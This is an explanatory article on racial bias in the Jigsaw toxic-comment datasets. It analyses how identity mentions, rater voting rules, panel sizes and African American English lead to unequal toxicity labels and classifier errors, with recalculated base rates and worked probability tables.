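# Racial bias in the Jigsaw toxic-comment data: how identity mentions, rater votes and dialect produce unequal errors

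## The comments, the toxicity labels and the software trained on them

Racial bias in the Jigsaw toxic-comment data is a pattern of unequal labels and of unequal errors in software trained on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid crowd workers, or raters, to judge how toxic comments from Wikipedia and news sites were, and published the results as two large datasets. The raters labelled comments that mention Black people as toxic more often than comments in general, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) trained on their labels tends to flag harmless comments about race. Separate studies have found that text in African American English (AAE) also receives higher toxicity scores. AAE is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans speak.

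### Comments from Wikipedia

Jigsaw's method was first used to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowdworkers label a sample of comments, then trained a classifier on those labels so that it could label the rest. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists 100,000 comments with ten judgements each, from about 4,000 workers, and machine-made labels for all of the roughly 95 million English talk-page comments from 2001 to 2015.

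About 5,000 workers rated roughly 160,000 Wikipedia talk-page comments for toxicity. According to the release page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, several workers from the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower rated each comment, and the files include some demographic data about the workers.

In December 2017 Jigsaw put the Wikipedia Talk data on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to build the most accurate model, for a contest that ran until March 2018. Jigsaw reduced the raters' votes to six yes-or-no labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy with 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. In that copy, a yes means that a majority of raters chose the label, so users can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or close.

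The dataset also has no column for the groups a comment mentions. The identity attack label marks only hostility towards people for who they are, so it doesn't cover neutral mentions, such as a comment on the history of a Black church.

### Comments from news sites

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, the company opened its archive of public comments to researchers. The comments were posted from 2015 to 2017 on about 50 English-language sites. According to TensorFlow, the archive has article numbers, publication numbers and timestamps but no user identifiers. Jigsaw added ratings for toxicity and identity mentions and used the result in a second Kaggle competition in 2019.

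The Civil Comments data has 1,999,514 comments, with 1,804,874 in the training part and 97,320 in each of the two test parts. Some papers give its size as nearly 2 million, and others give it as 1.8 million because they count only the training part.

Raters had to "Rate the toxicity of the comment", according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw paper that introduced the data, lists the four possible answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The scale is lopsided, with two grades of toxic and only one of harmless.

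*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a later Google study that used the same rating template, includes the template's definition of a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that will probably make people leave the discussion. The definition covers both a comment's manner and its effect, and "unreasonable" could include a good deal of ordinary political argument. Raters had to guess how other readers would react, and the data do not show whether anyone left.

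The raters made that guess without seeing the comment the author was replying to. A curt "No, you're wrong" reads differently in reply to a false accusation than it does on its own. Jigsaw later released 9,969 comments, a tiny fraction of the collection, whose raters could see the preceding comment.

Sources differ on how many people rated each comment. Duchêne and colleagues give ten, with more than 100 for some comments. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered Jigsaw's later release of almost 9,000 raters' individual votes and put the usual number at three to ten, with thousands for some comments. The first training example, shown on Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* page, had four raters, which fits VentureBeat's account better.

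Unlike the Wikipedia competition files, the Civil Comments files record how raters split. The toxicity column holds the fraction of a comment's raters who called it toxic. With four raters, the only possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For scoring, the competition counted a comment as toxic at 0.5 or above, though other cut-offs would produce different labels from the same votes.

| Columns | Contents |
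|---|---|
| Toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack, sexually explicit | Share of raters who chose each attribute, from 0 to 1 |
| 24 identity groups, among them Black, white, Asian and Latino | Share of identity raters who saw a reference to the group; blank where nobody rated identity |
| Two rater counts | Number of people who rated toxicity, and number who rated identity |
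| Date, publication, article, parent comment | Where and when the comment appeared |
| Approved or rejected, likes, disagree, funny, wow, sad | Moderation status and readers' reactions |

The toxicity labels are not all equally useful. Duchêne and colleagues found only 13 comments in the whole collection with a severe toxicity value above 0.5, and dropped that label from their benchmark.

### The comments with identity ratings

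For part of the collection, raters also answered questions such as "What races or ethnicities are referenced in the comment?" and picked groups from a list. Such a reference is called an identity mention. Borkan and colleagues preferred human readers to a word search because people notice references with no obvious keyword, such as their example "people who do not believe in any god".

A blank in an identity column means that raters were not asked whether the comment mentions that group. Filling the blanks with zeros labels about 1.5 million comments as free of identity mentions, although nobody checked them. Jigsaw chose some of the comments that were checked by using models that predicted identity content, so that raters would see such content often. The checked comments are therefore not a random sample, and they probably overstate how often people on news sites write about race, religion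 or sexuality.

Published sources put the number of comments with identity ratings at about 405,000 or 450,000, almost certainly because they count different parts of the data. TensorFlow's copy has 405,130 such comments in the training part and 21,293 and 21,577 in the two test parts. The total is 448,000, which Borkan and colleagues presumably rounded to 450,000. This explanation is inferred from the counts, but it is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' figure of 22% of the full dataset, since 448,000 out of 1,999,514 is 22.4%. VentureBeat gives a third number, roughly 250,000, for the first release of the competition data.

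### Mentioned race, the author's race and dialect

"Race in the data" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Take the sentence "The city elected its first Black mayor in November." It mentions race. Anybody could have written it.

If a Black commenter writes "The new bus timetable starts on Monday," nothing in the sentence indicates the commenter's race.

In the AAE dialect, the *be* in "She be working late on Fridays" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she usually works late on Fridays. The sentence does not mention race. Its author may well be Black, but the grammar does not prove it.

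The Civil Comments data record whether a comment mentions a race, but only for comments with identity ratings. A high value in the *black* column shows only that raters saw a reference to Black people, not that the author is Black. The data do not record the author's race or the comment's dialect, and without user identifiers a researcher cannot group an author's comments to make a guess. The Wikipedia competition data do not record mentioned race, author's race or dialect.

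A high rate of toxic labels on comments about Black people is therefore not evidence that comments by Black people are often labeled toxic. Researchers who want to study authors or dialect have to bring in other texts or infer the dialect from the wording. Goyal and colleagues also distinguish the rater's identity from the author's and the target's.

### Votes, harm and wrong flags

Suppose four raters read the sentence about working late and none of them calls it toxic. Its label is then "not toxic". This is a **proxy label**, a recorded label that stands in for what one wants to know. A moderator wants to know whether the comment does harm, but the data contain only the four raters' votes.

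A classifier now flags the same sentence as toxic. This is a **false positive**, a flag on a comment labelled "not toxic". The classifier may have learned to associate the habitual *be* with toxicity. The *be* is a **proxy feature**, which is a word, spelling or grammatical form that carries information about race without stating the author's race. Because of such features, a classifier can make this mistake without any racial data.

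If the classifier flags 20 of every 100 non-toxic comments with AAE grammar and 5 of every 100 without it (invented numbers), its false positive rate, the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, is 20% for the first set and 5% for the second. One wrong flag proves little, but a lasting gap of this kind is **predictive discrimination**, meaning systematically worse predictions for comments by or about one group than for others.

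Borkan and colleagues use a similar idea. They count a model as biased if its performance varies across groups, and they concede that the test works only if the labels themselves are reliable. If three of the four raters in the example had taken the grammar for mockery and voted "toxic", the classifier's flag would agree with the label. The statistics would then not count the flag as a false positive, even though the sentence would still be harmless.

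### Perspective, Detoxify and research benchmarks

The best-known software from this work is Perspective API, a service that returns toxicity scores for a piece of text. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 to help publishers with their comment sections. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) named the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia as the first to test it. Each site decides what to do with the scores.

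The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. If seven readers in ten would, the ideal score is 0.7. Users can easily mistake the score for a measure of severity, but a mildly rude comment that every reader finds toxic should score higher than a vicious allusion that half of them miss.

In a February 2021 press release, Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives a later figure of almost two billion uses a day, by more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. At that volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce nearly two million bad scores a day.

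The public datasets only partly explain what Perspective does. VentureBeat described data of this kind as underpinning the service, but *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a private training set of 38 million records. Jigsaw drew these from Perspective's own traffic, translated them into several languages and had people label them. Before training on these records, the model had already learned general patterns of language from web pages and from a private store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. A bias in the public data is therefore a good reason to test Perspective for the same bias, but it doesn't show that Perspective has it.

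Detoxify, a package of open toxicity classifiers from the company Unitary, has a more visible link to the public data. Its description in FRDCSA's software catalogue, *detoxify-20210114* (2021), refers users to the Civil Comments competition page for the full list of identity labels. For a later competition on the severity of toxic comments, Jigsaw suggested Unitary's open model as a starting point and both datasets as training data.

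Researchers also use the comments to compare models. Duchêne and colleagues trained 16 models on Civil Comments under the same conditions and compared their accuracy, speed and bias. Lees and colleagues tested Perspective's new model on CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark made from the same comments, to see how well it performed on text unlike its training data. The choices Jigsaw made about raters and columns before 2020 therefore affect the results of researchers who did not collect the data themselves.

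Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering users no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The datasets do not depend on the service. Jigsaw released them under CC0, a waiver that lets anyone copy and reuse them, and researchers are still using them in 2026.

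## Why comments that mention race are labelled toxic more often

The **base rate** of a set of comments is the share that raters called toxic. In Civil Comments, it is about 32% for comments that mention Black people and 28% for those that mention white people, compared with 8% for the whole collection. In the Wikipedia comments, the words "black" and "white" are much more weakly linked to toxic labels, while "gay" is very strongly linked to them.

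### Identity terms on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia Talk data has no identity columns, so Jigsaw's researchers searched the comments for identity terms. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) lists 51 of these terms and compares how often each one appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. The figures were 0.7% and 0.6% for "black", and 0.9% and 0.7% for "white".

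These frequencies give the chance that a toxic comment contains the word. To learn how often a comment with the word is toxic, one has to turn them round with Bayes' rule:

share of the term's comments that are toxic = (term's frequency in toxic comments × toxic share of all comments) ÷ term's frequency in all comments

Of the 31,866 comments that Dixon and colleagues held back for testing, 9.6% were toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives the same share for all 159,686 comments, so it must be about the same for the 127,820 training comments used for the word counts, which makes about 12,270 of them toxic. About 3% of these toxic comments, or 368, contain "gay". About 639 training comments contain the word in total, so about 58% of them are toxic. The same calculation for "black" gives 86 toxic comments out of 767, or 11%, and for "white" it gives 12%.

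| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Share of the term's comments that are toxic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
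| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The percentages in the last column are approximate because the published frequencies appear to be rounded to one digit. If so, the true figure could be between 44% and 75% for "gay" and between 9.6% and 13% for "black", where 9.6% is the average for all comments. The Wikipedia table is therefore good evidence of a skew against "gay" but very weak evidence of one against "black".

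A word search for "black" and "white" also counts phrases unrelated to race, such as "black hole" and "White House". These harmless uses probably pull the toxicity rates for both words towards the average. The rate for "gay" is probably less affected because the word has few other current meanings.

### Race mentions in Civil Comments

Human readers decided which groups each comment in Civil Comments mentions. Toxicity labels are far more skewed for comments that mention race, although the published rates differ.

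In Borkan and colleagues' table, 28.4% of comments that mention gay or lesbian people are labelled toxic. Duchêne and colleagues got 28.3% on the full two million comments. Neither table has a row for Black or white people. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) include both groups in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, but their rates are much lower throughout, at 19.7% for Black people, 17.8% for white people and 19.0% for gay or lesbian people. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) repeats these counts and rates.

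Borkan and colleagues had 10,997 comments about gay or lesbian people and Vaidya and colleagues had 11,060, yet the first table implies about 3,120 toxic comments and the second about 2,100. The groups are so close in size that different definitions of a mention can't explain the gap. Either the two teams used different thresholds for toxicity or somebody made a mistake.

Vaidya and colleagues state the usual cut-off for toxicity, a score of 0.5 or above. If their code instead required more than 0.5, it would have excluded every comment whose raters split evenly from the toxic class, and even splits are not unusual with four raters. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes this stricter cut-off on the same data, but it is only a guess that Vaidya's table used it too. A mistake is also possible, since their text gives 14.44% as the non-toxic share of comments with identity mentions, while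 their table gives it as the toxic share.

Raw counts with a stated rule are safer to use. *WILDS* (2020), the source of the CivilComments-WILDS benchmark, provides them for 133,782 comments, using a majority vote of the raters to decide both whether a comment is toxic and which groups it mentions. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of privacy-preserving training, provides a second count by listing group sizes for one of the original test parts, with 97,320 comments. The two sets overlap, so agreement between them checks the counting but adds little new evidence.

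| Group mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Share toxic, second count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% | – |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% | – |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% | – |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% | 13.5% |
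| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% | – |
| Asian | – | – | – | 9.7% |

The rates for men and women also match those of Borkan and colleagues (15.0% and 13.7%), which is another reason to prefer these counts to Vaidya's.

Comments that mention Asian people were labelled toxic at a rate close to the 8% average, so raters were not labelling comments toxic just for mentioning race. The count includes only 217 of these comments, so the true rate could easily be 6% or 14%, but it is far below 30%.

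The 8% is a slightly unfair comparison, because only comments with identity ratings can appear in the table, and those comments are toxic more often than the rest. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, split the rated comments in the training set by whether any rater had seen an identity mention. Of the comments with a mention, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of those without. Their counts give a rate of 11.4% for all rated comments. Comments about Black people were toxic nearly three times as often as that average, rather than four times.

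### Were most of these comments toxic?

Google makes a stronger claim on a teaching page for developers. It says an audit of Perspective's training set found that "the majority of comments containing identity terms" for race, religion and gender were toxic, and that these labels were correct.

In the published figures, most comments that mention race are not toxic. When 9.6% of all comments are toxic, a word has to be more than five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall before most comments containing it are toxic. "Gay" is six times as common, and "queer" is just below the threshold. "Black" is only 1.2 times as common and "white" 1.3 times, and the terms for religion are also far below the threshold. In Civil Comments, for every group in the table, less than a third of the comments mentioning it are toxic.

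Google may have had other data in mind, but Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw gave the size of the original training set as 127,820 comments, which matches the set that Dixon and colleagues used. On the slides for her talk *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman also makes a weaker claim than Google's, that frequently attacked identities are "overrepresented in toxic comments". That is true of "gay", but it describes how often toxic comments contain the word. Google seems to have reversed the finding into a claim about how often comments containing the word are toxic.

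The way a dataset is assembled can also produce a toxic majority among comments that mention race. To train their models, Islam and colleagues discarded most of the non-toxic comments, keeping two for each toxic one. In that training set, 72% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 32% in the unaltered test set. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged several collections of offensive and hateful text and had students label a sample. In that sample, 75% of the texts about Black people were toxic, but so were 48% of all the texts. The 72% and 75% figures are therefore weak evidence of how people write about race on an ordinary news site.

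### What could produce the gap

Some of the gap comes from real attacks. In *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022) had two new annotators read Civil Comments that at least half of the original raters had called identity attacks, and an expert settled disagreements. The annotators found prejudice against a group in 4,325 of the 5,409 comments in the final set, or 80%, which mostly supports the crowd raters' judgement. Race was the most common subject, with 2,202 comments.

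The 80% figure is slightly too high because the annotators' guidelines counted a comment as biased even if it only quoted someone else's prejudiced remark. The figure therefore includes people reporting racism as well as people expressing it. Identity attacks are also a minority of toxic comments. Duchêne and colleagues counted 14,761 identity attacks in the whole collection, compared with 159,782 toxic comments.

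Much of the rest may come from heated topics. A comment can be toxic and mention Black people without being toxic about them. Sahoo and colleagues quote a comment that calls Donald Trump the devil and says he hates Black people, Muslims, gays and others. It abuses Trump and sides with the groups it names, yet it would count towards each group's base rate. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), a statistics paper that uses Civil Comments as a test case, warns that the labels show that a comment is toxic and refers to a group, not that the toxicity is directed at the group.

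The comments date from 2015 to 2017, when police shootings and a bitter American election kept race in the news. People quarrelling under articles on these subjects would insult each other and mention race in the same comment. This would also fit the low rate of toxic labels on comments that mention Asian people, who were less central to those quarrels. The data include article numbers, so researchers can test this explanation by comparing comments that do and don't mention Black people under the same article. If the topic explains the gap, most of it should disappear in that comparison.

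The way Jigsaw chose comments for identity rating does not explain why, among the rated comments, those about Black people were toxic three times as often as those about Christians. Reichert and colleagues describe the choice as random, but the toxicity rates fit Jigsaw's use of models to preselect comments. If 8% of the training set is toxic and 11.4% of the rated comments are, then only about 7% of the unrated ones can be. Preselection therefore explains why the rated comments are more toxic than the rest. To explain the gap between groups as well, the models would have had to pick out the toxic comments about some groups and the mild ones about others.

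Comment length probably hides part of the correlation between mentions of race and toxicity labels instead of creating it. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be short, and Borkan and colleagues add that the imbalance for identity words was worst among short comments. But a longer comment is more likely to contain any given word. If length were the only factor, comments containing "black" would be longer than average and therefore less toxic than average. A fair comparison would set short comments against other short comments.

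Rater error is the remaining explanation and the hardest to measure. If the true toxicity rate for comments about Black people were 11.4%, the average for all rated comments, nearly two in three toxic labels on these comments would have to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues' annotators found no prejudice in 20% of the comments labelled as identity attacks, but some of those could still be plain insults, so 20% is not an error rate for toxic labels. The comparison is loose because the annotators reread only the identity attacks, but it makes error an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

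Comments that mention race are probably labelled toxic more often partly because comments about identity are hard to judge. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments on which groups of raters strongly disagreed mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the other comments. One comment in Sahoo and colleagues' set uses a racial slur while complaining that nobody hears about the trouble Black people live with. They judged it harmless if the author was Black and highly offensive otherwise, but the raters had no way to know the author's race. Raters' own beliefs about race may also affect these judgments.

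None of the sources shows how much of the 32% comes from each of these causes. Real attacks and heated topics together seem to account for most of it, and rater error for a smaller part.

### Why "white" is skewed almost as much as "black"

If attacks on the named group fully explained the toxic labels, comments that mention white people should be labelled toxic much less often than comments that mention Black people. The table shows a gap of only about three percentage points.

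The most likely reason is that the two rows share comments. A person writing about race in America often names both groups, and a toxic comment that names both counts once in each row. Sahoo and colleagues give an example: "Black idiot or white idiot. What is the difference?" *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* avoids this double counting by leaving out any comment that mentions several groups of the same kind. Recounting the table this way would show how much of the 28% comes from comments about white people alone.

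"White" also appears in accusations. In another of Sahoo and colleagues' examples, one commenter calls another a "white hating racist". The insult targets one person, and the comment mentions white people only as the group he supposedly hates. In a third example, a white commenter sarcastically agrees that "nasty white folks" need re-education. Some other comments are simply hostile to white people.

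Toxicity rates for Black and white people differ widely when annotators record whom a text targets. In Atil and colleagues' sample, 75% of the texts that target Black people are toxic, compared with 46% of those that target white people, which is slightly below the sample's average. Only 278 texts target white people, and they come from collections quite unlike a news site, so the exact percentages won't carry over to Civil Comments. Still, the difference is what one would expect if the high rate for "white" in Civil Comments mostly reflects arguments about race.

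A high base rate means that people often mention a group in hostile arguments, whether or not they are attacking that group, so the table does not rank groups by how often they are attacked.

### How an accurate correlation misleads a classifier

If every label in Civil Comments is right, then 32% of its comments that mention Black people are toxic. Someone who knew only that a comment from the dataset mentioned Black people would be right to estimate the chance that it was toxic at about a third.

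But a classifier can use the whole comment. Vaidya and colleagues give the example "I am a black woman, how can I help?" Hardly any polite offers of help are toxic, whoever makes them, so the word "black" should not change the score at all. The 32% is an average over slurs, quarrels about the police and remarks as mild as this one. A classifier that treats the word itself as a sign of toxicity gives the mild remark a higher score because the word also appears in slurs.

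Dixon and colleagues attribute the classifier's reliance on identity words, rather than the rest of the sentence, to a shortage of harmless training examples containing those words. Their models could take context into account, but by the calculation above, only about 270 of the 127,820 training comments were harmless and contained the word "gay". A model that simply counts the word against a comment is right about most comments that contain it, and is penalized very little for its errors. Jigsaw's first remedy was therefore to add more harmless examples.

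In the same training set, "black" was barely more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so the data give much less support for linking the word to toxicity. The link is far better supported in Civil Comments, where comments that mention Black people are labelled toxic about four times as often as comments overall.

The correlation also doesn't generalize, because it describes arguments on one set of news sites. On a Black church's message board, nearly every comment might mention Black people and almost none might be toxic. A classifier trained on Civil Comments would still treat comments that mention Black people as having about a one-in-three chance of being toxic.

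## How raters' votes become a label: majority, any-rater and vote-fraction rules

Suppose one of a comment's four raters calls it toxic. Under the **majority rule**, a comment is labeled toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, so this one is labeled non-toxic. Under the **any-rater rule**, one toxic vote is enough, so it is labeled toxic. A researcher can also use the **vote fraction**, here 0.25, as the label.

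The 32% base rate for comments that mention Black people comes from the majority rule. A different rule applied to the same votes would give different base rates and a different gap between groups.

### The arithmetic for five raters

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen rater calls a comment toxic, and let *n* raters vote independently. All of them call it harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so under the any-rater rule the chance of a toxic label is

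1 − (1 − p)^n

The majority rule requires at least k toxic votes, where k is n/2, rounded up if n is odd. The chance of getting them is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose the j raters who vote "toxic". With five raters, the sum is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

In an invented example, raters call each comment in one group toxic with probability 0.1 and each comment in a second group toxic with probability 0.2.

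| Label, with five raters | First group | Second group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average vote fraction | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Any-rater rule | 41% | 67% | 26 | 1.6 |
| Majority rule | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5 | 6.8 |

The any-rater rule widens the gap between groups in percentage points but narrows the ratio of their rates, while the majority rule narrows the gap and widens the ratio. If five raters vote independently, each with a small probability p of voting toxic, the any-rater probability is roughly 5p. The rule therefore multiplies both groups' rates by nearly five, and by less as p rises. The majority probability is roughly 10p³, so doubling p multiplies it by almost eight. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which rule is more unequal just because one subtracts the rates and the other divides them.

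This pattern depends on most raters finding the comments harmless. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) show that one rater's effect on a majority label equals the chance that the other raters split so evenly that this vote decides. With five identical raters, majority voting multiplies a small gap in p by 30p²(1 − p)², which is above 1 only when p is between about 0.24 and 0.76. If p is 0.45 for one group and 0.55 for the other, majority voting widens the 10-point gap to 19 points with five raters and to 39 points with 25.

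Singer and colleagues therefore describe majority voting in small crowds as a "bias accumulator". Their proof shows only that the gap has an upper bound, which rises with the square root of the number of raters. For the two groups in the table, the upper bound is 35 percentage points, while the actual gap is 5. Majority voting widens the gap on comments that divide raters but narrows it, in percentage points, on comments that few raters object to.

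### A tenth who notice, or a tenth who misread

If only a tenth of raters recognise a slur in a comment, the majority rule with five raters misses it more than 99 times in 100. Any raters who do recognise it are almost always outvoted. The any-rater rule catches it 41 times in 100.

The probabilities are the same for a harmless sentence in AAE whose grammar a tenth of raters mistake for aggression. But here the majority rule gives the right label more than 99 times in 100, while the any-rater rule wrongly labels the sentence toxic 41 times in 100 because of a few raters who don't know the dialect.

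*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The slur example supports this, but the dialect example contradicts it. Both kinds of error are plausible. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) found that majority labels in the sentiment data it examined agreed slightly less with Black raters than with white ones. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), however, outsiders rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black raters did.

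In the slur example, nine raters in ten miss the slur, so adding raters makes the majority label more certain to be wrong. Singer and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' majority labels approaches the true gap as the crowd grows, but only if reliable raters outweigh unreliable ones. In the worst case, where the unreliable raters are always wrong, raters who are right 70% of the time must make up more than 71% of the crowd.

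*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes inferring the rules by which different groups of raters judge content unsafe, then adding the rules unique to under-represented groups to those of the majority. In that method a rule can only make a verdict harsher, so it could catch the slur but couldn't clear a sentence in AAE that most raters had misread.

### Four raters or fifty

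Every comment so far has had five raters, but the number varies in Civil Comments. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) found that the 1.8 million training comments had between three and 4,936 raters each.

| Raters per comment | Comments | Share of all comments | Share labelled toxic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,185,412 | 65.7% | 0.3% |
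| 5–10 | 542,226 | 30.0% | 11.4% |
| 11–50 | 7,207 | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| 51–100 | 68,645 | 3.8% | 75.1% |
| More than 100 | 1,331 | 0.07% | 57.9% |

If each rater has a 10% chance of calling a comment toxic, the any-rater rule labels it toxic 34% of the time with four raters and 99.5% of the time with fifty. If the chance is 2%, those figures are 8% and 64%. An any-rater label in these data therefore depends partly on how many people Jigsaw asked.

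Panel sizes clearly aren't random, so this can do more than add noise. Comments with more than fifty raters make up 3.9% of the collection but 44% of its toxic comments. Larger panels can't produce that by themselves, because they make a majority toxic label less likely for any comment that most readers find harmless. Jigsaw said in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* that some comments went to far more raters because of sampling and efforts to improve accuracy. It may have asked more people to rate a comment when the first votes, or a model's output, suggested that it was toxic.

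If so, comments about Black people probably had large panels more often than other comments, because more of them are toxic. The any-rater rule would then raise their base rate further, simply because more raters voted on them. The files record the number of raters, so a researcher can avoid this by comparing only comments with four raters, or by drawing four votes at random from each larger panel. The second method is better, because hardly any comments with four raters are toxic.

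The any-rater rule would also label far more of the collection toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used 1.25 million of these comments, of which 7.6% are toxic by the majority rule. Of the rest, 73% had no vote for toxicity or for any subtype such as insult. So at most about 33% of the 1.25 million had a toxic vote, roughly four times the majority figure.

Vote fractions have a different problem, which is that they are imprecise when few people rate a comment. Arhin and colleagues compare a comment that one of three raters calls toxic with another that 100 of 1,000 raters call toxic. The first scores 0.33 and the second 0.10, but the first may not be more toxic. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would object is 1% to 91% for the first comment and 8% to 12% for the second.

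The number of votes per comment can also change what researchers conclude. With all of the raters' votes, Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one randomly chosen vote per comment, the ratio for the same conversations was 1.63. Single votes misclassify more comments, which shrinks the measured difference between the two sets of replies.

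### Ties

Two thirds of the comments in Civil Comments had four raters, whose votes could tie. The majority rule used here counts a two–two split as toxic. Some researchers require more than half the votes, which makes a tied comment non-toxic.

| Label, with four raters | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 5.2% | 18.1% | 13 | 3.5 |
| More than half | 0.4% | 2.7% | 2 | 7.4 |
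| Any rater | 34% | 59% | 25 | 1.7 |

Counting ties as toxic makes a toxic label 14 times as likely at p = 0.1. Unlike in the five-rater table, the gap between the groups now grows both in percentage points and as a ratio. Adding a fifth rater would cut the first group's rate from 5.2% to 0.9%, because two votes would no longer be enough for a toxic label.

The competition, Yue and *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) count ties as toxic, but *Your fairness may vary* and *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) don't. The two groups' results are therefore based on different labels, even though both use Jigsaw's votes.

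The number of ties is unclear from published counts. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* counts 144,334 toxic comments in the training set, or 8.0%. Arhin and colleagues give the same cut-off, 0.5 or above, but count 120,084, or 6.7%. They may have left out ties despite that cut-off, or they may have recalculated the fractions from the individual votes, which they must have had, since they report 8,899 separate raters.

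If the stated cut-off is correct, at most 3,028 of the four-rater comments can be ties. Ties would then matter much less than the formula suggests, perhaps because Jigsaw sent divided comments to more raters. If ties were left out, the missing 24,250 comments could all be ties, and the choice of how to treat them would change about a sixth of the toxic labels.

### When votes are not independent

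The formulas give the chance that a comment is labeled toxic when its raters are random, independent draws from a pool. To apply them to a group of comments, one must also know how p varies from comment to comment. If half of a group's comments have p = 0 and the other half have p = 0.2, the average is still 0.1. But with five raters, the any-rater rule labels 34% of the group toxic, instead of the 41% it would label if every comment had p = 0.1, and the majority rule labels 2.9% instead of 0.9%.

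If all raters agree that one comment in ten is toxic and the rest are harmless, both rules label 10% of comments toxic. The choice of rule matters only where raters disagree. The average vote fraction for comments about Black people is not enough to calculate their any-rater base rate.

Raters can also all make the same mistake. Yue reports on 9,903 Civil Comments replies that new raters later judged with the preceding comment in view. They called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who hadn't seen that comment. Some of the difference may come from using different people. But if missing context makes a reply look rude, it does so for everyone who rates it, so a panel of ten is hardly better than one person. A panel in which nobody knows AAE has the same problem.

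Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that when judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them may not bring the error rate to zero. In their model, each judge is right more often than not, but sometimes many judges are wrong together. A method that treats their votes as independent counts this agreement as strong evidence, so its error rate stays above zero however many judges vote. The judges in the paper are AI models, but the proof depends only on the pattern of votes and would apply equally to people.

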